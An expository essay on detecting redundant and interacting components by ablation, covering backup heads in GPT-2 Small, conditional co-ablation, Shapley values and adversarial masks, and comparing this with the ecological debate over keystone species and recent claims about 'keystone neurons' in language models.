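Suppose a system works as long as at least one of its two parts works. If a working system scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, removing either part alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that the system needs neither.

As with the two heads that each added 3 to the right answer's logit, this can happen without any compensation. To detect it, a researcher removes both parts and compares the damage with the sum of the single removals:

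interaction = damage without A and B − damage without A − damage without B

| How A and B combine | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The system needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the system needs only one of two parts, the damage from removing each part alone adds up to less than the damage from removing both, and if it needs both parts, the sum is twice the joint damage. A researcher can predict the joint damage from this sum only when the interaction between the parts is zero.

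### Causes that are each enough

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when either of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies one of their examples to interpretability. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A simple counterfactual test counts Suzy's throw as a cause only if the bottle would have survived without it. Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test, and Billy's fails for the same reason. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test to a network, so it can miss every member of a redundant group.

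In preemption, which is slightly different, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause but miss the second. This is true only if the second cause is an imperfect substitute, because if Billy never misses, the bottle still breaks when Suzy is stopped.

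In Mueller's example of how overdetermination could arise in a network, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and each activates a third neuron that predicts the names of countries. Suppose the third neuron's activation levels off near 1, reaching 0.95 with either input alone and 0.97 with both. Ablating one input lowers the activation by 0.02, but ablating both lowers it by 0.97.

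In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The contributions of components usually add up, so removing any one measurably lowers the score. But the answer can still be overdetermined, because a lower score may be enough to produce it. In the two-component network that Khemais constructed, ablating either component leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating both brings the score to 0, so the network no longer favours either answer.

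Researchers can also create the problem by keeping only components whose effect exceeds some cut-off. If ten heads each add 0.1 to a logit and the cut-off is 0.2, the researcher discards all ten, although together they add 1. Mueller argues that such omissions could bias the findings, because networks may encode some behaviours more redundantly than others. The more redundantly encoded behaviours would then seem to have fewer causes than they do.

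### Species that matter together

Mills and colleagues similarly noted that removing several non-keystone species may change a community as much as removing a keystone would. For instance, if any one of three grazers can keep a shore free of algae, removing just one will leave the shore clear, but removing all three will let algae grow.

The obvious remedy is to remove the species in every combination, but each additional species doubles the number of treatments. Three species require seven removals and a control. Ten require 1,023 removals and a control, which at four plots each would take 4,096 plots, compared with the 24 in the Portal experiment.

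Path analysis requires far fewer treatments. The ecologist draws a diagram of which species affect which, estimates the strength of each link from how the species vary together, and adds up the paths to predict removals that nobody has carried out. But the usual form assumes that effects add, so it can fail in the very cases that call for joint removals. If every plot in the data has at least two of the three grazers, each grazer will seem to have no effect on the algae, and the ecologist will predict that removing all three has no effect either.

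### When a second removal reduces the damage

Removing a second species can also undo some of the harm from removing the first. Sahasrabudhe and Motter (2011), in *Rescuing ecosystems from extinction cascades through compensatory perturbations*, looked for such cases in simulated food webs. In one web of 11 species, removing a species at the bottom drove two others extinct, leaving eight. Removing a fourth species soon after the first saved those two, leaving nine. (The paper gives the totals as nine and ten, which does not fit a web of 11.) The fourth species had no feeding link with any of the other three, so an ecologist could not have picked it out from a list of who eats whom.

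In many of the simulations, the extra species removed shared a prey with a species in danger, so its removal left more food for that species. Across model webs of 15 species, a single extra removal reduced the number of extinctions in about half or more of the cascades. An extra removal could not save a species that had lost every source of food, but such cases made up at most about a quarter of the later extinctions. Sahasrabudhe and Motter also modelled two real food webs, from Chesapeake Bay and the Coachella Valley, which were so robust that producing an appreciable number of cascades required removing three species at once.

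The timing of a removal matters too. In one simulated web, losing one species led to nine more extinctions, but removing one of those nine early saved the other eight. In the models, a population that falls below a small threshold is permanently extinct, so a removal made after that point cannot save it.

On Santa Cruz Island in California, introduced pigs attracted golden eagles, which also hunted the island's foxes and nearly wiped them out. Managers used food-web models to help decide whether to remove the pigs or the eagles first. They captured and removed the eagles, then killed the pigs. If they had killed the pigs first, the eagles would presumably have hunted the remaining foxes more heavily.

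In a network with fixed weights and fixed replacement values, the order of ablation makes no difference, because the final run is the same whichever component the researcher removed first. The order does matter if the researcher retrains the network between removals or uses one result to choose the next removal. Suppose someone simplifies the two-part system by permanently discarding any part whose removal doesn't reduce performance. They will discard whichever of A and B they test first, and then find that they have to keep the other. They might report the surviving part as the important one, although it survived only because they tested it second.

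Ablating more of a network can also reduce the damage. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports an example in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The researchers ablated heads by replacing their outputs with the values they had on a sentence with three unrelated names. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, because their outputs then favoured the wrong name. A researcher who knew only one of these two effects would get the direction of the other wrong.

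### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of GPT-2 Small's heads is impossible. There are 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all sizes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this work by starting from components that the researcher has already found, such as the three name movers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
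2. Ablate each remaining head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the known set, then ablate each remaining head in addition, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3.

The highest-scoring heads are those whose effect grows most when the known set is missing. A head that matters equally with or without the known set scores zero, however important it is.

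The size of a change is a weighted variance, averaged over the texts:

size = sum over tokens of probability × (change in logit − average change)²

The average change and the size are both weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate them. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2, and an ablation lowers only the logit for "Paris", by 1. The average change is −0.8, and the size is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the ablation lowers both logits by 1, the size is zero, since the probabilities stay the same.

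The subtraction captures more than interactions between pairs. Suppose any one of three heads, X, Y and Z, is enough for the right answer. Removing two of them still costs nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Removing all three costs 1, which leaves an interaction of 1 that belongs to the three heads together. If the researcher already knows about X and Y, then

effect of Z without X and Y − effect of Z alone = interaction of X and Z + interaction of Y and Z + interaction of all three

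In this case, 1 − 0 = 0 + 0 + 1. The paper proves that, in general, the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the known set. The researcher gets the sum without measuring each interaction, but can't tell from it which members are responsible.

The paper also proves that some measurements of an intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simplified version of the proof uses a model in which

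logit = base + q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its ablation. The backup's output b is normally 1. An irrelevant component also outputs 1, but no later part of the model uses it. While q is 1, the last term is zero, so ablating the backup or changing its output slightly has no effect on the logit, and the same is true of the irrelevant component. Any score based only on output, derivative and single-ablation effect must therefore rank the two equally. When q is 0, the logit becomes base + b, so ablating the backup lowers it by 1, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

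The proof leaves open some ways of finding backups in an intact model. A researcher who could read the formula would see the backup, and one who compared components might notice that the backup is active on the same texts as the main component. The researchers tried such a comparison. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, and this identified the known backups nearly as well as their own method.

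### How well it finds the known backups

The researchers tested conditional co-ablation on the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues documented, mixed in with 133 other heads. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Damage from single ablation | 0.603 |
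| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The list had errors near the top despite its AUC of 0.941. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Comparing the two states seems to matter more than how size is measured, since the gradient-based method reached 0.938 when the researchers applied it before and after the removal and took the difference.

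They also measured the joint damage directly, as the fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the single ablations. The losses from ablating the two groups separately add up to 0.58 of the total loss of 1.30, so the remaining 0.72 is an interaction between the groups.

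The researchers tested whether removing any three influential heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method also worked better with an incomplete starting set than with a contaminated one. Starting with only one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced it to 0.74.

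Finally, the researchers used the method to fill a gap in a circuit. They ablated the name movers in the full model and in a circuit without the backups, and defined incompleteness as the difference between the two losses. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding eight heads chosen only for their large effect after the ablation reduced it to 0.18. Only one of those eight was a documented backup, so low incompleteness doesn't establish that the added heads are the right ones.

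The evidence from other settings is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of component, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the researchers ablated four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten highly ranked heads. In every model, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. The gradient-based ranking of the intact models did just as well, with a factor of 6.9.

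### Dividing the joint damage

Conditional co-ablation requires a known set to start from, while Shapley values treat every component alike. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Keinan and colleagues applied them to artificial and biological neural networks in 2004, and Ghorbani and Zou applied them to individual neurons in 2020.

To calculate Shapley values, a researcher removes all the parts one at a time, records the additional damage from each removal, and averages each part's figure over every possible order. In the system where either part is enough, removing A first does 0 damage and then removing B does 1. The figures are reversed if B goes first, so each part has a Shapley value of ½. Shapley values always add up to the damage from removing all the parts, whereas the single removals here add up to 0.

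But when the system needs both parts, removing the first does damage of 1 and removing the second does no further damage, so the Shapley values are again ½ each. They are also ½ when each part supplies half. The values divide the damage fairly, but we can't tell from them whether the parts are interchangeable, jointly necessary or independent.

Shapley values raise another difficulty in the invented system with parts A to D. Removing A lowers performance by 5 if its backup D is present and by 50 if not, so A's Shapley value is 27.5. Removing D lowers performance by 0 if A is present and by 45 if not, so D's value is 22.5. B and C keep their values of 30 and 20. D now ranks above C, although it contributes nothing while the system is intact. This ranking is reasonable for an engineer who expects parts to fail in any combination, but misleading for someone explaining how the intact system produces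 its output.

When a model has many components, researchers have to estimate their Shapley values from a random sample of removal orders. On average, half of the other components are already missing when a given one is removed. A language model without half of its attention heads may barely work, so much of a head's Shapley value could reflect its effect on a model that hardly resembles the one under study.

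### Removing a part and restoring it

Activation patching can distinguish the cases that Shapley values treat alike. A researcher can start from a normal run and give one component its value from an altered input, which resembles removing it. Or they can start from the altered input and restore that one component to its normal value. If A is one component and B is the rest of the network, the results are

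| How A and B combine | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The system needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two parts, the Shapley value of one part is the average of the loss from removing it while the other is present and the gain from restoring it while the other is absent. The average discards the difference between the loss and the gain. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that this difference is an interaction between the part and the paths around it.

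In GPT-2 Small, restoring one of the name movers raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.29. It ranked first among the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. Nine heads that help the model detect repeated words all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them did by restoration. These heads pass information to later heads, so restoring one of them alone has little effect.

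Interactions are small when the two inputs are similar. When the researchers changed a single word from singular to plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. When they replaced the names with unrelated ones, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Close agreement is evidence that the ranking does not depend on the state of the rest of the network, but only for that pair of inputs.

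A large difference between the gain from restoring a component and the loss from removing it does not identify the other components involved. Three backup heads had a larger gain than loss, which suggests that something else can do their work. Yet ablating the name movers changed the effect of removing each of these heads by no more than 0.02. Another backup head showed little difference, but the loss from removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone, a link that only the joint ablation revealed. The paper proves that the damage from removing a set equals the sum of the single losses plus an interaction for every group of two or more members. The circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million such interactions.

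### Searching for a harmful combination

Another approach is to look for the most damaging combination of parts that someone has declared unimportant. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this with a small language model of 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and writes another. For every token, a second network predicts each piece's importance, g, from 0 to 1. The researchers then keep only a share of the piece:

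share kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The set of shares is called a mask. The researchers train the pieces and the importance predictions together, so that the output changes as little as possible under any mask while few pieces count as important.

They choose r in two ways. Random masks test typical combinations, and adversarial masks come from an optimiser that searches for values of r that change the output most. The difference matters when many pieces are interchangeable. Suppose any one of 20 pieces is enough, and all 20 have a predicted importance of 0. A random mask that removed each piece with probability one half would remove all 20 about once in a million tries, while an optimiser could find that combination much sooner.

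Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces be harmless, because removing them all together is too weak a test. Two pieces might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one does. The stricter rule counts both as important.

In the system where either part is enough, the predicted importances of A and B can't both be 0, because a mask could then remove both parts. But A can have an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, because every mask then keeps A. Training favours this solution because it has fewer important parts. The resulting set of parts is enough for the behaviour but may leave out others that could have done the same work.

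The trained model used about 205 pieces per token. It was fairly robust to random masks, but much less so to masks optimised to change its output. The divergence between the masked and original outputs, where 0 would mean identical probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a little noise, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise normally cancels, but an optimiser that removes only the negative half shifts the output by 5. To limit this effect, they make the optimiser use the same mask on many texts at once, so that it has to find consistent faults rather than accidents of a single text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which combinations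 a researcher might realistically remove.

### Choosing a method

The number of runs these methods require varies enormously. The table gives the number for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on one set of texts, except in the last row.

| Method | What a researcher can learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | What the model loses without each head | 145 runs |
| Ablation of every pair | Which two heads depend on each other | About 10,400 runs |
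| Conditional co-ablation | Which heads matter more without a known set | 284 runs for three known heads |
| Shapley values | How much damage each head does on average over all orders of removal | About 2 × 10⁴³ runs for exact values, or 144 per sampled order |
| Patching in both directions | Whether a head's effect depends on the rest of the model | 290 runs |
| Adversarial masks | Whether any combination of "unimportant" pieces matters | 400,000 training steps for a model of 67 million weights |

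Combining the methods that need less compute can make up for the weaknesses of each. Conditional co-ablation doesn't help choose the starting set, and single ablations won't suggest one if every head in a group is fully redundant. Restoring heads one at a time can identify a head to start with, because a head that is enough by itself will improve the answer. Mueller similarly recommends activating components as well as ablating them. The researcher can then ablate the head identified by restoration and look for others whose effects have grown. If three or more heads are interchangeable, ablating one will not expose the rest, so the researcher would have to ablate all the heads that passed the restoration test and then restore them one by one.

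## Calling a part a keystone: from starfish to neurons

Removal experiments sometimes reveal a few parts that a system can hardly do without. Ecologists have called such species keystones since 1969, when Paine described the starfish *Pisaster* as the keystone of its community, and in 2026 a group of AI researchers applied the term to neurons. Calling a part a keystone implies that losing it does great damage and that most other parts matter much less. Ecologists have argued for more than thirty years about what evidence such a claim needs.

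### The case against the label

In 1993, Mills and colleagues reviewed how ecologists were using the term "keystone" and found five kinds: predators, prey, plants that feed many animals, pollinators and seed dispersers, and species such as beavers that alter the habitat. Some of these uses implied opposite effects of removal. Removing a keystone predator was supposed to lower the number of species. But in a model from 1977, a keystone prey species survives heavy predation and so keeps predators numerous, which harms more vulnerable prey. Removing it would raise the number of species.

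Mills and colleagues also looked for published cases in which someone had called a species a keystone and said what its removal would do to the community. They found four, and in each, about half of the community disappeared or was expected to. They warned against turning this into a rule. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because only two of the four losses had been observed after a removal, and the studies measured different things: species on a rock, grazing animals, the total weight of birds and mammals, and genera of extinct mammals.

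Ecologists have no definition of a keystone species that two of them could apply and get the same answer, so the best test is to remove each candidate and monitor a list of species chosen in advance. Nobody can do this for every species, so ecologists test the ones they already suspect. Other species that matter just as much may never be called keystones because nobody has removed them.

Mills and colleagues' deepest objection was that "keystone species" sounds like a description of the species itself. *Pisaster* has five arms wherever it lives, but its effect on a shore depends on the setting, which other species live there and how they respond. They recommended dropping the label and studying the strengths of interactions instead. They admitted that ecologists would lose a popular term for explaining their work to policymakers, but thought that better conservation policies would make up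 for it.

### An index of community importance

Power and colleagues replied in 1996, with both Paine and Mills among the authors. They defined a keystone as a species whose effect is "large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance", and gave a formula for the disproportion, which they called community importance:

CI = [(tN − tD) ÷ tN] ÷ p

Here tN is some trait of the intact community, such as the number of species, and tD is the same trait after the species is removed. The species' proportional abundance, p, is usually its biomass divided by the biomass of all the other species. A CI of 1 means the effect is in proportion to the species' abundance, and a keystone's CI is far above 1 or far below −1. CI is negative if the trait increases after the removal.

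Suppose a predator's biomass is 2 percent of the other species' combined biomass, and removing it cuts the number of species by half, from 20 to 10. Its CI is 0.5 ÷ 0.02, or 25. Now suppose a kelp's biomass is 50 percent of the other species' combined biomass, and removing it also leaves 10 species. Its CI is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The two removals do the same damage, but only the predator is a keystone. Power and colleagues call species like the kelp dominant. Forest trees and reef-building corals are also dominant species, and their communities depend on them because they are so abundant.

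A keystone must have a large total effect as well as a high CI, because a tiny effect divided by an even tinier abundance can still be a large number. The total effect has to be large enough to detect in a noisy natural system and to change that system profoundly. Power and colleagues imagine a virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might be far out of proportion to its biomass, but it would not be a keystone, whereas a distemper virus that kills lions might be.

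They set no numerical thresholds, and they called the positions of keystone and dominant species in their diagram "educated guesses". Using the index therefore still requires judgement, but researchers must state which trait and which measure of abundance their claim concerns.

The choice of trait can reverse the sign of the index. On Paine's shore, the number of species occupying the rock fell from 15 to eight without starfish, a proportional change of +0.47. The count that includes animals living in the mussel bed rose from about 45 to more than 300, a proportional change of −5.7 or greater in magnitude. Dividing both changes by the same p gives indices with opposite signs, the second at least 12 times the size of the first.

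The formula also caps positive CI values at 1/p, because a trait can't fall by more than 100 percent, but negative values have no limit, because a trait can rise by any amount. If a removal destroys the trait completely, the CI is exactly 1/p and depends only on how abundant the species was.

*Top-down identification of keystone taxa in the microbiome* distinguishes two forms of the index. One relates the trait to changes in a species' abundance, and the other compares the community with and without the species. Power and colleagues define the first with a derivative that includes indirect effects, but note that in practice ecologists usually remove the species entirely.

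### The same starfish on a sheltered shore

Power and colleagues largely accepted the objection about setting. On wave-exposed headlands in Oregon, *Pisaster* is clearly a keystone. In sheltered spots, sometimes only tens of metres away, its predation had little or no effect. Fewer young prey arrived there, and at one site shifting sand buried the mussels on the lower shore before starfish could make much difference. An ecologist who removed starfish only from that site would have concluded that they were unimportant.

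They list similar cases from many habitats. Fish in some Californian rivers act as keystones after scouring winter floods but not in drought years. On South Pacific islands, large fruit-eating bats probably play a keystone role only where people have exterminated the large fruit-eating birds, which can also spread seeds. The bats matter more there because the birds are gone, even if the bats themselves have not changed, just as a backup head in GPT-2 Small matters more after researchers remove the name movers.

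Power and colleagues describe a survey of well-studied marine and freshwater systems that looked for traits that would let ecologists recognise a keystone without removing it. Predators that preferred the dominant prey turned up both in systems with a keystone and in systems without one, and none of 11 other traits of predators, prey or habitats consistently separated the two. Traits can suggest which species to remove, but ecologists still have to do the removal to find out whether a species is a keystone. Power and colleagues complained that the field was already full of "untested anecdotal" keystones.

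### Later appraisals

The confusion continued after the 1996 definition. *Revising the Keystone Species Concept for Conservation* (Halm, 2024) lists 11 definitions published between 1969 and 2023. Some keep the comparison with abundance, but Cottee-Jones and Whittaker proposed "demonstrable importance for ecosystem function", which would also include dominant species.

Shukla, Gaynor and colleagues (2023), in *The diversity of animals identified as keystone species*, found 230 animal species that researchers had called keystones. The label was based on a study's own experiments, observations or food-web models for 123 of them, and on a review of earlier studies for the other 107. Very few studies reported the data needed to calculate an index like CI. Shukla and colleagues argue that keystone status should not be a yes-or-no matter. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on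 ‘Keystone Species’* (2024) discussed whether the metaphor had lost its mathematical meaning.

Halm thinks the keystone concept is too useful and too widespread to discard, but objects to how selectively people apply it. Burmese pythons, introduced to Florida through the pet trade, are few compared with other species there but have greatly reduced several mammal populations. The pythons fit many of the definitions of a keystone, but conservationists rarely call them that, because they use the word for species they want to protect. Halm recommends using the term neutrally, for any species with the required effect.

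Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin (2025), in *Keystone Predation*, reviewed evidence for the process Paine described in starfish, in which a predator helps weaker competitors by preferentially eating a stronger one. They found 25 studies that had changed the number of predators mainly to test for this. Ten supported it, in seven the result depended on temperature, wave exposure or nutrients, and eight did not support it. Those eight all involved prey that can move around, unlike mussels and barnacles. The review covers only papers that used the phrase "keystone predation", so it may have missed many relevant experiments, but those it found show that the process is far from universal.

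### Finding keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that language models use for every kind of task. They count any single row or column of the weight tables in a model's attention and MLP layers as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons by this count.

The researchers gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the whole response. They kept only the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the layer on all four prompts, and ranked them. They then set the outputs of a growing share of these neurons to zero and tested the model on four benchmarks. In every model, removing a very small set made the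 benchmark scores collapse.

The table shows the results for two models, along with a control in which the same number of randomly chosen neurons were removed. MMLU tests general knowledge, Math500 tests mathematics, MGSM tests arithmetic in several languages, and EvalPlus tests programming. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here web pages from the C4 dataset. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

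| Model | Neurons set to zero | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 | 11.78 |
| | 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| | 90 random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.770 | 0.545 | 11.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.842 | 0.669 | 15.74 |
| | 126 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.53 |
| | 126 random | 0.824 | 0.638 | 0.856 | 0.651 | 17.15 |

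The 90 neurons are 0.0072 percent of the Llama model's total. Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 random neurons, 1,600 times as many, before all four scores fell to zero. To test other explanations, they also removed 90 random neurons from a single type of weight table, which did little damage. Removing neurons with especially large weights did more damage, cutting the Math500 score from 0.748 to 0.108 in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it did not reduce every score to zero.

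Using zero as the replacement value does not explain the collapse either. The Llama model's scores were still zero when the researchers set its keystone neurons to their average activation from one of the prompts, or to their activation at the first token of the response. This is surprising because these neurons' activations vary relatively little from token to token, so an average should usually be close to their normal value. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the exact values. Replacing each keystone neuron with a random one from the same part of the same layer also caused a collapse.

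These controls are more thorough than the evidence behind most of the species on Shukla and colleagues' list. But none of them involved removing equally active neurons from outside the set, such as ones that were highly active on only one of the prompts, so we can't tell how much it matters that the neurons were active on all four prompts. A neuron that was very active only on mathematics problems might be just as essential.

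### What counts as abundance in a network

We can calculate the community importance of the 90 neurons, although Ji and colleagues do not. If we measure abundance by the number of neurons, p is 0.000072. The benchmark scores fell by 100 percent, so CI is 1 ÷ 0.000072, or about 13,900.

Because the scores fell to zero, this figure is just 1/p and depends only on the fraction of neurons removed. It would be the same whether the model had originally scored 0.9 or 0.1 on every benchmark. It is still useful for comparison. The 144,000 random neurons that caused a similar collapse were 10 percent of the total, so their CI is 10.

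Even the random set's CI of 10 is well above 1, though a random set should be typical of the model. A CI above 1 therefore means less in a network than Power and colleagues intended. Many parts of a network have to work together to produce a correct answer, so removing a tenth of them can make it fail completely. Comparing a set with random sets of the same size is a better test of whether it is unusual.

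The index also magnifies noise when p is very small. Removing 90 random neurons from the Llama model lowered its Math500 score from 0.496 to 0.486, a difference of five questions out of 500, but this gives a CI of about 280. These neurons don't qualify as a keystone because a keystone's total effect must also be large.

Counting neurons may be the wrong way to measure abundance. Power and colleagues prefer biomass to the number of individuals, though they leave the choice to the researcher. One possible counterpart of biomass is a neuron's share of the network's total activation. Ji and colleagues chose their neurons for being highly active, so by this measure the neurons are abundant and begin to resemble trees or kelp.

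Their paper does not report the set's share of all activation. If each of the 90 neurons were 100 times as active as the average neuron, p would be about 0.7 percent and CI about 140. At 1,000 times the average, CI would be about 14. For CI to fall to 1, the 90 neurons would need as much activation as all the other neurons combined. They could therefore be far more active than average and still qualify as keystones, but their CI might be a thousand times smaller than the one based on counting neurons.

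Activation has another problem as a measure of abundance. An animal's biomass can't change without changing the animal, but many neurons' activations can be rescaled without changing what the model computes. Suppose one of these neurons outputs 100 and the next part of the network multiplies that by 0.01. Rescaling the weights so that the neuron outputs 1 and the next part multiplies it by 1 would cut its activation by 99 percent. The neuron might then miss the cut-off for being highly active, even though removing it would do exactly as much damage as before.

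### Small changes and complete removal

Instead of only removing the keystone neurons, Ji and colleagues also multiplied their outputs by various factors, which is similar to changing a species' abundance. In two versions of Qwen2.5, very small changes made little difference, but moderate increases or decreases sharply lowered the average score. Much larger changes to randomly chosen neurons did little harm to the score.

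The two forms of the index can therefore give very different values. If performance is best when the neurons have their normal strength, raising or lowering that strength very slightly hardly changes performance. A CI based on such a tiny change would be close to zero, while the one based on removal is in the thousands. An engineer deciding how precisely to store these neurons' values would learn more from the whole curve than from either number.

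### What exactly collapsed

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25. A score of exactly 0 suggests that the damaged models had stopped giving answers that could be scored. The neurons may be necessary for producing any usable response. The score is poor evidence about whether the models also lost their knowledge of history or medicine.

The perplexity figures for Qwen3-8B also suggest that some abilities survived. All four benchmark scores fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, so the model could still predict the next token in ordinary text reasonably well. With p at 0.000101, CI is about 9,900 for the benchmarks and about −2,400 for perplexity. In the Llama model, perplexity rose to 522, so it also lost most of its ability to predict text. The damage to the two models is very different, though Ji and colleagues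 describe both results as a collapse of capability.

The random control for Qwen3-8B needs the same caution. Removing 126 random neurons left MMLU, MGSM and EvalPlus almost unchanged but cut Math500 from 0.942 to 0.638, which gives a CI of about 3,200 for mathematics. A researcher who had tested only Math500 might have called those random neurons keystones too. Several other models that write out long chains of reasoning also lost much of their Math500 score after a random removal. Perhaps a small disturbance has more chances to cause a fatal mistake in a long answer. A random set may also have happened to include an important neuron. Repeating the removal with different random sets would show whether it did.

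### A set of neurons in one state of the model

Ji and colleagues removed the 90 "keystone neurons" together and do not report the effect of removing each one alone. The collapse might be due to a single neuron, or it might happen only when many are missing. Power and colleagues suggested "keystone guild" as a provisional name for groups of species whose separate effects are unknown. Here, "keystone set" would be more accurate than "keystone neurons", which suggests that each neuron is a keystone.

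Ji and colleagues argue that the set is a property of the model and does not depend on the prompts used to find it. They repeated the selection with five groups of prompts that shared no questions. For each pair of resulting sets, they measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. The average overlap was 97 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 74 and 95 percent in the other models.

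This is good evidence that the same neurons are highly active on different questions from the same four benchmarks, but weaker evidence that removing them has the same effect everywhere. *Pisaster* was easy to find on both exposed and sheltered shores, but its effect differed between them. Testing the neurons on other kinds of text, such as poetry or casual conversation, would be closer to comparing shores.

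Further training can also change which neurons are keystones. Ji and colleagues found 151 keystone neurons in the basic version of Mixtral, a model from the company Mistral, and 6,400 in the version trained to follow instructions. In Google's Gemma 3, this kind of training replaced many of the original keystone neurons with others. In most of the other models, the two versions shared much of their set of keystone neurons, so the role seems fairly stable but not permanent.

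Keystone neurons may also be useful targets for training. When Ji and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems, updating every weight lowered its Math500 score from 49.6 to 31.4 percent, while updating only the keystone neurons raised it to 51.2 percent. But they did not compare this with training an equally small number of other neurons, so some of the benefit may come from changing very little of the model.

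### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Researchers also treat an experimental result as a property of the components when they call a set of them "the addition circuit". The name suggests that the model uses the same components for every addition problem, and that their function is specific to addition. Li and Subramani tested both claims on the circuits from their study of zero and mean ablation. Each circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of a task's examples.

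They measured consistency as the share of each example's top-ranked components that belonged to the circuit for the whole task. They measured specificity as the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit was removed, minus the average fall when the circuits of the other five tasks were removed instead. If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition problems by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowered it by 59 on average, the specificity gap would be only 1 point.

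| Parts in the circuit | Method of finding them | Share of each example's parts in the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | Edge attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | Edge attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

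Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs are consistent but hardly specific. Removing a task's circuit seriously harms performance on that task, but removing the circuit for an unrelated task harms it nearly as much. A researcher who tested the addition circuit only on addition would find it necessary and could easily miss that the model needs most of the same components for science questions.

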